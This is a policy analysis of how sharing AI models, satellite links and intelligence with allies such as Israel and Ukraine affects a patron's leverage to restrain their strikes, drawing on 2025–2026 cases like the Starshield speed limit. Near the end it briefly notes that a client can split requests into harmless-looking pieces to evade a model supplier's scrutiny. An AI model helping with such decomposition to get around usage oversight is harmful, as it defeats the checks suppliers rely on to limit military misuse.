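Trump hoped for a quick victory, while Netanyahu wanted to break Iran and its allies even if that took longer, according to the Associated Press' *Netanyahu and Trump are at odds over the war they started together* (2026). In March Israel bombed a major Iranian gas field, and Iran retaliated against energy plants in the Gulf. "I told him, 'Don't do that,'" Trump said. But two people familiar with the matter said the United States had known of the plan beforehand. Either Trump objected and Israel ignored him, or he let the attack happen and disowned it when the consequences were bad.

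The clearest dispute came in June. On June 7, Israel bombed a building in Beirut, where it was fighting the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah, and killed two people. Iran fired missiles at Israel the same day. Trump urged Israel to hold back because he was trying to reach a deal with Iran, and told the Financial Times that he, not Netanyahu, called "all the shots". Israel bombed Iran a few hours later.

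That was only part of what Israel had planned. Eichner (2026), in *Behind Israel's halted Iran strike*, reported that dozens of fighter jets were ready for a much wider attack when Trump called Netanyahu and told him Israel would be on its own if it went ahead. Trump accepted that Israel had to respond but wanted a small response, and Netanyahu cancelled the wider attack. Eichner's sources also said that the Israeli military had given US Central Command every detail of the Beirut strike, including the target list, and that Trump had approved such a strike in principle. They had reason to make Israel look cooperative, but their account explains how Washington found out about the larger plan in time. The two militaries were fighting a war together and were in constant contact, which had not been the case over Doha.

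It is therefore unclear how far Israel defied anyone that night. Katz (2026), in *Striking Iran without US green light strengthened Israeli deterrence*, thinks the two governments may have quietly agreed on the limited strike because it showed Tehran that dragging out the talks had consequences. Israeli politicians prefer to describe it as defiance. Israel National News' *Energy Minister* (2026) quotes the minister, Eli Cohen, boasting that American officials had asked Israel not to respond to attacks from Iran and Lebanon "and we attacked". Outsiders should discount both governments' accounts, since Cohen had a political reason to sound independent after his government lost an election, and the president had one to sound surprised when petrol prices were unpopular.

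### When Israel held back

The best recent example of a client accepting restraint came at the end of November 2026, when Netanyahu asked for American backing to attack Iran again and dropped the idea after he did not get it, according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet, *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week* (2026). A regional security official said that Israel had been "a step away" from attacking. Netanyahu had offered to strike alone, but he wanted the United States to help defend Israel against Iranian retaliation.

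In the crisis game's terms, Netanyahu wanted his patron to cover part of Israel's losses, and Washington declined. Trump told Ravid (2026), in *Trump to Axios*, that Israel needed a settled government before it struck Iran and that he had not approved a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu criticizes Trump's delay in Iran strike decision* reported an American official's warning that an attack without approval would end Netanyahu's relationship with Trump.

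There are reasons for doubt. Netanyahu's office called the Associated Press report "fake news", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's request to launch Israeli strike on Iran*. Netanyahu's coalition had lost its majority in October, and his likely successor, Gadi Eisenkot, had told him he would oppose any attack outside a wider American one. Netanyahu may have feared Eisenkot's opposition as much as Trump's. Trump had also put off his decision about Iran until the new year, so Israel may have agreed only to wait.

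Still, two refusals within six months support the same conclusion. In June the head of the Israeli military had said that it could strike Iran alone but preferred to keep the partnership (Ettinger, 2026, *Netanyahu says Trump pressed him to curb Israel's response to Iranian attacks*). In both cases, Israel seems to have held back because it did not want to face Iran's missiles without American help. In the twelve-day war of 2025, American forces fired more than 100 of their most advanced interceptors to protect Israel.

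Software that finds Iranian targets adds little to what Israel can already do. Software that found mobile missile launchers before they fired, or made Israeli interceptors more effective, would reduce Israel's need for American protection. That would weaken the threat of losing this protection, which worked in June and November. Sharing the more defensive kind of AI could therefore do more to reduce a patron's ability to restrain its ally, even though it sounds safer.

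### Ukraine's software and its allies' data

Ukraine depends on outside data far more than Israel does, and it began the war with much less software of its own. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022, and the company's programs now help Ukraine find targets, as Maven does for NATO. Karp has credited them with most of the targeting in Ukraine, though he has a commercial interest in that claim. Ukraine has also built its own tools. The defence ministry says its recognition software, Avengers, spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone video, and the Ukrainian-made Delta system shows commanders where that equipment is.

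The most useful help came from people as well as software. At a US base in Wiesbaden, Germany, American and allied officers gave Ukraine the coordinates of Russian forces. They called these "points of interest" so that nobody could accuse them of choosing targets. Under their rules, they withheld some information, including the locations of Russia's most senior commanders.

Those rules failed in a case much like that of the missile commander in the border town. In spring 2022 American officials learned that General Valery Gerasimov, Russia's top officer, was going to visit the front. They did not tell Ukraine, because they feared that killing him could lead to war between Russia and the United States. The Ukrainians found out anyway. Washington asked them to call off the attack, but they answered that they had already launched it, the New York Times reported in December 2022. The strike killed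 dozens of Russians, though not Gerasimov. Withholding the intelligence did not restrain Ukraine, because Ukraine had another way to get it.

Shared data may have led to an unwanted attack in April 2022, when Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The New York Times later reported that American officers had noticed the ship during a routine call with their Ukrainian counterparts and passed on its position. According to the report, the Americans had not known that Ukraine had a missile that could reach the ship, and they were angry that Ukraine sank it without telling them. Ukrainian officers have credited their own radar. If the American version is right, this is the closest example in either war of an ally using shared data to go further than its patron wanted, though the missile was Ukrainian-built and no one has mentioned any use of AI.

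### Strikes deep inside Russia

In early 2024 Ukraine began to hit oil refineries hundreds of kilometres inside Russia. The Financial Times reported in March that the Biden administration had urged Ukraine to stop, for fear of higher oil prices and Russian retaliation. The attacks continued. Ukraine used its own long-range drones, so the limits on how it could use American missiles did not apply.

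AI and allied data played some part in Ukraine's drone attacks. A source close to the drone programme told CNN that each drone carried a computer loaded with satellite and terrain data, and used a basic form of AI to find its way when Russia jammed its navigation signals. The source said Ukraine planned the flights in advance "with our allies", but did not name them. An ally other than the United States may have helped with an attack that the United States opposed. When an alliance has several suppliers, the patron that objects is not always the one providing the help that matters.

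American policy then changed. By the second half of 2025, the Trump administration was supplying intelligence for strikes on Russian energy sites, including advice on routes and timing, the Financial Times reported that October. The United States was now helping with the kind of attack it had opposed the year before, though Ukraine's aims had hardly changed. Anyone who measures restraint by counting unwanted attacks therefore needs to establish what the patron wanted at the time of each one.

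Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars were more dangerous. In May 2024 its drones struck stations near Armavir and Orsk that watch for incoming nuclear missiles. The Washington Post reported that American officials told Kyiv they were worried Russia might think somebody was trying to blind it before a nuclear attack. The officials also said the stations had played no part in the war, but a Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to track Ukrainian weapons. Better targeting software would not have settled this disagreement over what the stations were for.

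On June 1, 2025, the day before Ukrainian and Russian negotiators met in Istanbul, drones hidden in lorries attacked bomber bases across Russia, including one in Siberia. Ukrainian officials said the attack had destroyed or damaged about a third of Russia's strategic bombers. American officials thought the number of aircraft hit was about half what Ukraine claimed. The White House said Ukraine had not told Trump beforehand.

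Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had prepared the operation for a year and a half. It said that some drones switched to AI when they lost their signal and followed a planned route to the target. As far as outsiders know, the SBU built that software itself from widely available parts. The drones were small and cheap, and they travelled to Siberia by lorry. They would still have got there if Washington had refused to share any frontier model with Ukraine.

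### Why stakes and home-made weapons explain so much

Both governments believe they are fighting for their countries' survival, and both had the weapons to act alone. Those two facts explain most of the entries in the table, even without AI. They are also consistent with the restraint that did occur, since Israel stopped when it risked losing protection it could not replace.

But an effect would be hardest to see in Israel and Ukraine, because Israel already had some of the best intelligence services in the world and Ukraine has had years of practice. Shared AI should matter most to a government that wants to strike a rival but lacks the analysts to find targets. News reports have not described such a government using shared AI to strike a rival, perhaps because few of them had good access before 2026.

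A finding that shared AI has had no effect would be premature. Much of the record consists of anonymous remarks by officials with an interest in how events are portrayed, and it covers only attacks large enough to draw a president's objection. If AI led a client to kill a few more junior officers each month than its patron wanted, the press would probably not have reported it.

### What record would show an effect

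The client's own target files would be the most direct evidence. In the story of the missile commander, they would show that the air force had once given up looking for him because it had too few analysts, and that it found him only after the patron's software arrived. The files would also have to record when the patron objected.

Counts of attacks would help answer this question if they included the ones the patron did not mind. A hypothetical client carries out 10 strikes a month, one of which its patron opposes. With shared AI it carries out 100, of which the patron opposes 10. The client is no more defiant, because the patron still opposes one strike in ten, but the patron now has ten chances a month of being drawn into a war it did not want. If the patron opposed 30 of the 100, the AI would also have made the client bolder or the patron easier to ignore.

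Accidental interruptions in access to the models would be even stronger evidence. Any allied military that relied on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 lost them for about two weeks through no fault of its own. If it carried out fewer strikes against the patron's wishes during that time and returned to its earlier rate afterwards, while a similar ally with other suppliers showed no such change, the models would be a likely cause of the additional strikes. But two weeks is short, and a military with finished target lists could work through them without any model, so a small effect would be easy to miss.

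Developers' logs contain some of the evidence on whether allies have used shared AI to go further than the patron wanted. The patron's liaison officers have more of it in their records of what they asked the client not to do. Combining the two would require a government willing to find out that its own technology had helped an ally ignore its requests.

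## Can the supplier restrain an ally by cutting off a service?

A supplier can hurt an ally within hours by cutting off a service, but there is little sign that this changes which targets the ally attacks. In four recent cases, a supplier slowed or stopped a service an ally was using in a war. The ally clearly changed course in only one of them, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal in March 2025, six days after Washington stopped sharing some of its intelligence. Washington had also halted weapons deliveries that week, so the intelligence pause was not the only pressure on Ukraine. The cases mostly involved satellite links, intelligence and cloud storage, and none involved a patron withdrawing a frontier model from an ally to stop an attack.

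### How a service differs from a weapon

Cutting off a service can take effect sooner than stopping deliveries of weapons, because the supplier has to keep providing the service, while the client keeps any weapons it has already received. A country that steers its drones through a supplier's satellites loses control of them as soon as the supplier switches off the link. If the same country had 200 missiles and fired five a day, it could keep going for 40 days after deliveries stopped.

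This gives the patron more time to object, because it can cut the link while the drones are in the air, provided it knows where they are going.

A supplier can also limit a service without ending it. Elon Musk's company SpaceX has to know roughly where a terminal is to connect it to Starlink, its satellite internet network, so it can refuse to serve a particular area. It can also disconnect terminals that move too fast, or serve only those on a list. In early 2026, after a Russian drone flew into Kyiv's government district, Ukraine gave Musk evidence that Russian forces were controlling such drones through Starlink. SpaceX built a list of Ukrainian users in about a day and shut the Russians out, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel.

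Services also give a supplier power over weapons it did not make. Ukraine builds many of its own drones, which no foreign government can recall, but some of them cannot complete a mission without an American satellite link.

Hosted AI is a service in this sense, and model weights are a delivered good. The supplier of a hosted model can slow its replies, refuse some kinds of request or close one customer's account.

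### The Starshield limits of 2026

Starshield is the version of Starlink that SpaceX sells to governments. It uses the same satellites, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer. Ukraine's fast drones came to depend on Starshield in 2025, when ordinary Starlink stopped working on drones flying faster than about 160 km/h, as the spaceflight commentator Georgy Trishkin explained in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). He said Starlink had never worked over Russia. Drones that crossed the border switched to other connections, including Russian mobile networks, using Russian SIM cards.

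*Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that Zelensky asked Donald Trump in the Oval Office on July 28, 2026, to help persuade Musk to let Ukraine use Starlink to guide strikes inside Russia. Trump did not commit to doing so. Ukraine was short of American Patriot interceptors and was looking for other ways to reduce Russia's missile and drone attacks.

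Zelensky told reporters in August that Musk thought using Starlink inside Russia would be a significant and dangerous escalation (Fortune, 2026). According to the Kyiv Independent, Zelensky said his defence ministry had told him that Musk had already agreed and only Trump's approval was missing. Zelensky persuaded Trump, then learned that Musk had not agreed, and Trump accused him of a trick. If Zelensky's account is right, Trump was willing to allow the use at that point, but Musk, the company's owner, was not.

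By October Washington had also repeatedly asked Ukraine to stop its drone strikes on Russian refineries. Trump blamed the strikes for the high energy prices that were hurting his party before the midterm elections. Experts mostly blamed the war with Iran, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). On October 9, Trump's envoys told Ukrainian officials in Miami that they were frustrated by the attacks. On October 13, Zelensky told NPR that the administration had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine stopped the refinery strikes.

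The next day, Ukrainian units reported that their Starshield terminals were losing connection above 100 miles per hour (161 km/h). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, said that the armed forces had not been told in advance and that the limit had disrupted several missions. The missile warnings also seem to have stopped for a time. Trump said on October 14 that the United States was still sharing intelligence, but four days later Zoria (2026) reported in *Ballistic missile warnings are back, but the Starlink cap stays, Zelenskyy says* that the warnings had resumed.

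The speed limit lasted about ten days. On October 24 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) announced that connections were stable above 400 km/h. On November 12 Zelensky again reported a 161 km/h limit, this time along the front line and over occupied territory. The dispute was ongoing in early December.

### Who slowed the service, and why

Nobody has admitted giving the order. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that it came from inside the White House and reached the Pentagon's leaders as a message that the service needed slowing, but they did not say who had made the decision. A senior American official said the president had never requested this, which left open whether one of his staff had. Musk wrote on October 15 that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit is up to the military or the president. Trump said the next day that he had not ordered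 it and did not know who had.

Suspicion then moved to Musk. On October 20 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had ordered the slowdown himself, according to Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026). Sources for other reports agreed, including those for CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. Some officials told the Journal that he had acted alone, while others said he had first spoken to senior members of the administration, including Trump. The Telegraph's sources said that Musk had proposed lower speeds to Trump, and one of them said that Trump agreed. Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine's military Starlink service?* (2026) collects these accounts and adds that, after the uproar began, SpaceX contacted the White House to agree on a statement that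 the two had coordinated.

These accounts may be compatible. If Musk proposed the limit, somebody in the White House approved it, and an aide told the Pentagon, then the anonymous sources could all be right and only the public denials would be misleading. This is a guess, though, and officials had good reason to blame someone else for a decision that had caused panic in Kyiv. PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) describes the administration's officials and their allies blaming one another.

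By December there were also more innocent explanations. According to *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026), Ukrainian officials said that SpaceX had cited a technical issue, while Musk said he had restricted only Starlink. On December 2 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were not final (Militarnyi, *Rubio*, 2026). The new limit was the same 100 miles per hour that already applied to ordinary Starlink, so SpaceX may have begun treating Ukraine's military terminals as ordinary ones while the paperwork was incomplete. That would fit both Musk's and Rubio's statements, but it would not explain why the terminals worked at full speed until mid-October and again from October 24.

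The purpose is just as uncertain. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026) quotes the Journal's report that both Musk and Trump were angry about the refinery attacks. The timing suggests punishment or pressure. Musk had also long feared escalation, and confusion over contracts may have played a part.

### What the limit did to Ukraine's drones

Some drones stopped in mid-flight and fell, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. Ukrainian officials said the speed limit made it harder to strike Russian forces and supply lines in occupied territory. It also slowed the interceptor drones that shoot down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. An ordinary propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h and the jet-powered type much faster, so an interceptor that loses its link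 at 161 km/h cannot catch either.

It is harder to say how much protection Ukraine lost. Its record against jet-powered drones was improving in late October, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) presents the disruptions as a threat to that progress. The limit would not have affected interceptors that use other radio links, but the interception rate might have improved faster without it.

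The limit was badly suited to stopping the refinery attacks, because the drones that reach refineries deep inside Russia already had to fly most of the way without Starlink. It could work only by hurting Ukraine elsewhere until Kyiv gave in. There is no public evidence that Kyiv did. When the service returned, the defence minister, Evgeniy Khmara, credited Zelensky's direct dialogue "at the highest level" and mentioned no concession, though he probably would not have announced one.

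### Three earlier cut-offs

The table sets the Starshield case beside the others.

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Effect on the client's conduct | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Ukrainian advances that Musk reportedly feared would provoke Russia | Immediate | One encirclement failed, but the offensive later succeeded | Troops lost communications in battle |
| American intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | Zelensky's quarrel with Trump over peace talks | Days | Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal | Weaker defence, especially in Kursk |
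| Microsoft and an Israeli unit, September 2025 | Press reports of mass surveillance | Seven weeks | None known, except that the unit moved its data | The company lost what influence it had |
| Starshield in Ukraine, from October 2026 | Unclear, but it came during the refinery dispute | Overnight, without warning | No public sign of a change | Slower interceptor drones |

Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Elon Musk that in 2022 Musk ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea because he thought a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol might lead to nuclear retaliation. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off and that he had refused a request to provide it. He wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed (Insurance Journal, 2025).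 Ukrainian sea drones still attacked the harbour on October 29, 2022. Russia suspended its part in a grain export deal for a few days and did not use nuclear weapons.

In the other case, Musk ordered SpaceX to shut off coverage over parts of the front in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake land in the south, according to a Reuters investigation that ARISE News summarised. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that the troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, in the Kherson region, because of the shutdown. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, the shutdown stopped an operation, but Ukraine retook the town and the city of Kherson within two months. Washington had little formal control over either decision, since the Pentagon did not sign its own contract for Ukraine's Starlink service until 2023.

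The US pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine is the clearest case of a patron openly withholding a service to change a client's policy. Trump quarrelled publicly with Zelensky on February 28, 2025, and his administration suspended military aid on March 3 and restricted intelligence on March 5. Defense One (2025) reported that officials confirmed they wanted to press Kyiv into negotiations with Russia. The US satellite mapping agency also cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the government had bought, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted by Good Morning America.

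The United States tried not to weaken Ukraine's defences. The Kyiv Independent's *US shares intelligence with Ukraine for defense* reports that two defence officials told CNN the United States was still sharing information that helped Ukraine defend itself, but not information for attacks on Russian troops. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said much the same on March 10, according to the newspaper's *US hasn't stopped sharing defense-related intelligence with Ukraine, Trump's envoy says*.

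The next day, at talks in Jeddah, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington lifted the restrictions. The satellite images were back a day later, according to Euromaidan Press. Ukraine's concession was limited, because the ceasefire would begin only if Russia agreed, and Russia did not. The pause changed Ukraine's diplomatic position, but it does not show that Ukraine would have called off an attack it thought essential.

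The pause hurt Ukrainian forces at the front, though people disagree about how much. Some soldiers in Kursk and near Pokrovsk lost functions in their battle software but called this an inconvenience. Russian troops retook Sudzha, the largest town Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, within days of the Jeddah talks. They had been closing in on the Ukrainian supply road for weeks, so the pause may only have sped up the loss.

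Microsoft moved much more slowly. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, but the company did not announce its cut-off until September 25. By then the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands, the Guardian reported, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's servers. The offensive in Gaza City continued. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel, which suggests that it wanted to stop one use of its products rather than influence the war.

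### Limits on attack that also weaken defence

A patron that objects to one kind of attack wants a limit that affects only that kind. The intelligence pause came closest, because an agency can send a warning of an incoming missile without sending a photograph of a Russian barracks. Even then, intelligence for attack was hard to separate from intelligence for defense. Reports of Russian troops gathering behind the front help Ukraine choose targets, but they also help its generals decide where to send reinforcements.

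A speed limit is much cruder, because an interceptor and an attack drone may both fly at 200 km/h. A patron could instead allow full service over Ukrainian-held land and none beyond it, but that could also hinder defense, because Ukrainian interceptors try to catch Russian drones over occupied territory before they reach the cities. Zelensky complained in November about the limit over that territory.

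Weakening a client's defences can increase its reasons to attack. Zelensky had asked for Starlink inside Russia partly because he was running out of ways to stop Russian missiles and drones. A government that can no longer shoot them down has more reason to bomb the places they come from. In the crisis game, a client that expects to lose more from war becomes more cautious, but Ukraine was already at war and could not avoid the losses by being cautious.

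### When the company decides

SpaceX has its own interests in these wars. Mascaro and colleagues reported that two NATO countries' intelligence services suspected Russia of developing a weapon to destroy Starlink satellites with clouds of shrapnel. A company in that position has its own fear of entrapment and may refuse a request that its government would approve, as Musk seems to have done in the summer of 2026. Microsoft worried instead about accusations from its employees and the press that it was helping with mass surveillance.

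If a company acts for its own reasons, the client learns little about what its patron wants. On October 14 and 15, Ukrainian officials called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out who had slowed their terminals. They were told it was a White House decision, but the White House would not say so publicly. A client in that position will try to find the right person to complain to. It has less reason to change its conduct, because it cannot be sure that doing so would restore the service.

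The confusion may suit the supplier in other ways. Gupta expected suppliers to slow a service quietly and deny it, which would spare them a public quarrel with an ally. But a threat works only if the client knows what would end it. In October the Ukrainians could at least guess what that was, since Trump's envoys had complained about the refineries a few days earlier.

Other customers also judge the supplier by its decisions. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly asked Musk whether he was "playing politics" with his products again and told him his European customers were watching.

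### Threats that cost too much to carry out

Losing a service can be worse than losing weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Cutoff of US Intelligence Could Harm Ukraine More Than Arms Halt* (2025) argued that Europe had replaced some American arms by November 2025 but could not easily replace American intelligence. The Trump administration was then threatening to suspend its support unless Ukraine accepted a peace framework by Thanksgiving. The deadline passed without an agreement, and the United States kept sharing intelligence.

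A threat to end every service may not be believable, because carrying it out could hurt the patron more than the client's behavior does. Suppose a campaign of strikes benefits the client by 3 and harms the patron by 5 (all the numbers here are invented). Ending every service would harm the client by 20, but it would also harm the patron by 12, because the client might lose the war. The client therefore expects the patron to tolerate the strikes, and continues them. If the patron instead threatened a small limit that harmed the client by 2 and itself by 1, the client would believe the threat but would rather accept the limit than give up the strikes. A limit that harmed the client by 4 and the patron by 2 would be both believable and enough to stop the strikes. Services that help mainly with attacks are the most likely to allow such a limit, because the patron loses little by stopping them.

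The numbers depend on how much the patron cares whether the client loses. A president who cares little can credibly threaten to end all support, which may be why Ukraine moved so quickly in March 2025. Making that threat would also confirm his other allies' fear of abandonment.

A patron can weaken even a believable threat by suggesting that the cutoff will be short. On the first day of the 2025 pause, American officials said that it might be short (Superville and Klepper, *Trump administration pauses flow of intelligence to Ukraine*). A client that expects its service back within a week has a reason to wait rather than comply. Ukraine did not wait, perhaps because accepting a ceasefire that Russia would probably reject was less harmful than a week without intelligence.

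### What satellite links and cloud storage predict about AI

Withdrawing an AI model would probably hurt a client more slowly than cutting a satellite link. A drone that loses its link may crash within minutes. An intelligence unit that loses its model still has the target lists and translations the model produced and the software flaws it found, and can work through them for days or weeks. A cut-off could therefore slow a long campaign but would rarely stop the next attack. In the story of the missile commander, the patron would have had to end access before the afternoon in which the air force found him, because once his address was on file, the air force no longer needed the model.

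Real-time AI is an exception. If officers used a hosted model to sort live drone video and assign interceptors, they would notice its loss almost at once, much as the Ukrainian drone crews did. The loss would also affect both defence and attack.

Microsoft's case is a better guide to how a client would recover. The Israeli unit had to move an enormous store of recordings and seems to have done so within days. A client that only sends questions to a model has much less to move. It could switch its software to another company's model, or to one it had downloaded, and most of the delay would come from testing the replacement and rewriting instructions that suited the old one. The best rival model might be less capable, which would matter more for finding software flaws than for translating phone calls. The client would therefore lose some time and quality, whereas when Ukraine lost Starshield,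 nothing else could fully replace the connection.

A model's supplier could in principle distinguish offensive from defensive use better than SpaceX can, because it may be able to read what the client asks. It could refuse to rank targets in one country while still helping to find missile launchers that threaten the client's cities. But a client can split a request for the same analysis into harmless-looking pieces, and some military customers will insist on a contract under which the supplier reads nothing. The supplier would then have only crude limits, such as a cap on the number of requests.

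A supplier could also secretly make a model worse, which it cannot do with a satellite link. Ukrainian crews discovered the speed limit within a day because their drones lost connection at the same speed every time, but an army might take weeks to notice that its software had become slightly worse at telling a missile launcher from a lorry. Secretly degrading the model would not restrain the army, which would have no reason to change its behaviour if it did not know about the penalty. It would also be dangerous, because the army would keep attacking with worse information and might hit a third country's troops or a bus full of civilians.

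A supplier that can cut off a service quickly cannot necessarily limit the cut-off to the users it intends. Anthropic could not single out foreign users in June 2026, while SpaceX needed about a day to separate Ukrainian terminals from Russian ones. A defence ministry with its own contract would be much easier to single out than a foreigner using a public website, so a patron could probably cut off one allied army without disrupting service to the others.

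AI may also weaken the leverage patrons have from other services. Some of the drones that attacked Russia's bomber bases could reportedly find their own way to a target after losing their signal, and a drone that can do this does not need Starshield for the last part of the flight. If a patron gives an ally good navigation software for its drones, they might keep flying the next time the patron slows the satellite link.

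## Would refusing to share, or sharing on stricter terms, work better?

Refusing to share AI would slow most allies down, but it would probably give the patron less power to restrain them than careful sharing would, because they could use other software and the patron would have nothing to withdraw. Stricter terms could give the patron more time to object to an attack. Their main weakness is that an ally can avoid most of them by doing its most sensitive work on another system.

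### What an ally can use instead

An ally without its patron's best model could most easily substitute one that anyone can download. The French company Mistral, Amazon and several Chinese companies all publish the weights of large models. The best of these are only six months to a year behind the best closed models, so the ally would still have a fairly good one.

The patron, meanwhile, would lose sight of the work, because nobody outside the ally's own ministry logs what its officers ask a downloaded model.

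An ally could also rent a hosted model from a Chinese company. Gupta points out that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's security services on demand, so the ally would be switching from a supplier that Washington can command to one under Beijing's command. A NATO member would be very unlikely to use such a model for targeting, but a country that already buys weapons from both sides might.

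Building a national model is the most expensive option, and it gives governments less independence than they hope. South Korea has committed $75 billion to "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, but its model project runs on leased Nvidia chips. India's national AI programme has deployed over 38,000 AI chips, all of them foreign. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes countries seeking their own technology even when it costs more or works less well. Bego adds that a fall in the value of AI companies could shift effort from frontier models to cheaper open ones, which would give a refused ally more options.

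In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear weapons research, although British scientists had helped to develop the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the two countries resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. The refusal may have delayed the British bomb but did not prevent it, and an ally that was refused a language model could find a substitute much more easily.

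Refusal makes most sense when time is short. If a war looks likely this month and the ally would need a year to find an equal substitute, withholding a model that finds software flaws could prevent a dangerous attack. Refusal also makes sense when a client has few other suppliers and has ambitions that the patron opposes.

### The search for another Starlink

Satellite links are the best-documented example of allies trying to escape a supplier. After SpaceX limited Ukraine's military terminals in October 2026, one US ally told Defense One, "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it" (Tucker, 2026, *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*). Germany had particular cause to complain because it was paying for Ukraine's service under a contract that ran to April 2027, according to РБК-Україна's *Обмежений Starlink для ЗСУ оплачує Німеччина,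 контракт розрахований до квітня 2027* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said, however, that the contracts were not final.

Europe has only one large alternative to Starlink in orbit. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) describes OneWeb, a Franco-British network with more than 600 satellites. Its terminals cost up to $10,000, and even the portable military version weighs about nine kilograms. A soldier can carry a Starlink terminal in a backpack and set it up in minutes.

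Ukraine has several other projects under way, but none will help soon. Its first communications satellite, built by Ukraine's HIMERA and Denmark's GomSpace, reached orbit on October 1. On October 22 the defence ministry signed a letter of intent with Finland's ICEYE and Nokia (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye and Nokia Look to Develop Satcom Capability for Ukraine*). The companies expect to launch the first satellites of their wider programme in 2028. Canada's Telesat has offered to share the network it is building (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*). The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said Ukraine should get access to the EU's existing government satellite service from 2027, but he rated it below the system the EU plans to build (Vivdych, 2026, *EU defense commissioner*).

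That planned system, IRIS², will have 348 satellites, with first launches due by 2029, according to ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Europe expands its Starlink rival to 348 satellites* puts the cost at €15.6 billion. Telecompaper's *German armed forces plan satellite constellation in low Earth orbit* reports that Germany is also planning its own military network of 600 satellites. That network would cost €15 billion, including ten years of operation, according to *Bericht* (2026), an item on the news site FinanzNachrichten.

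Europe was already looking for alternatives before Musk imposed his limits. The EU signed the IRIS² contract in December 2024 and enlarged the network in August 2026, two months before Ukraine's terminals slowed down. By June, Germany already planned to spend about €35 billion on military space, according to Aviation Week's *German Companies Mobilize For Local Military Space Race*. Ukraine's letter of intent with the Finnish companies, however, came eight days after the limits. The October dispute seems to have sped up a search that began with earlier worries about American reliability.

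The search for alternatives to Starlink has not yet reduced SpaceX's leverage much. Ukraine's first satellite went up on a SpaceX rocket, and OneWeb's next 32 satellites will too. An ally that wants to replace Starlink needs years and billions of euros, and SpaceX keeps most of its leverage in the meantime. The supplier of a hosted AI model would keep its leverage for less time, because an army could switch to a downloaded model within weeks if it accepted somewhat worse results. Matching the frontier would still take years.

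### An ally that feels abandoned

An ally that doubts its patron's commitment may become more dangerous. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea against the wishes of President Park Chung-hee. Within a few years his government was secretly working on nuclear weapons and had arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. American officials warned Seoul that the whole relationship was at risk, and it dropped the purchase in early 1976.

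Fear of abandonment helped to start South Korea's nuclear weapons programme, and the country's remaining dependence on the United States let Washington stop the purchase. Withholding software deprives an ally of much less than withdrawing a division of soldiers does, and no country is known to have sought nuclear weapons because it was refused software. The danger is greater when a refusal adds to other bad signs, as it would for Europeans who already doubt that the United States would defend them.

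Doubt about outside help can also make an ally fight sooner. In May 1967 Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Lyndon Johnson asked Israel to wait while he organised an international fleet to reopen them. Few countries offered ships, and Israel attacked on June 5. It was also in a hurry because it had called up its reserves and could not keep them in uniform for long. In the crisis game, less help makes a client more cautious, but the game has only one round, so it leaves out the possibility that a client that expects to be weaker next year may prefer to fight now.

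### Seven ways to tighten the terms

A patron that does share can ask for more than the present terms, which mostly cover security and onward transfer. The table shows how each stricter term would affect the four quantities and what the ally would have to give up.

| Term | Main effect on restraint | What the ally gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access instead of weights | More leverage, and more warning time if the patron can read the logs | Control of the model in wartime |
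| Defensive functions only | Less ability to attack | Help with finding targets and breaking into networks |
| Advance notice and consultation | More warning time | Secrecy before an attack |
| Joint staffs | More warning time | Privacy in planning |
| Records the patron can inspect | More warning time, and less willingness if officers expect questions | Secrecy about sources and mistakes |
| Agreements that expire | More leverage at each renewal | Certainty about next year's supply |
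| Joint consent | More leverage, in the form of a veto | Freedom to act alone |

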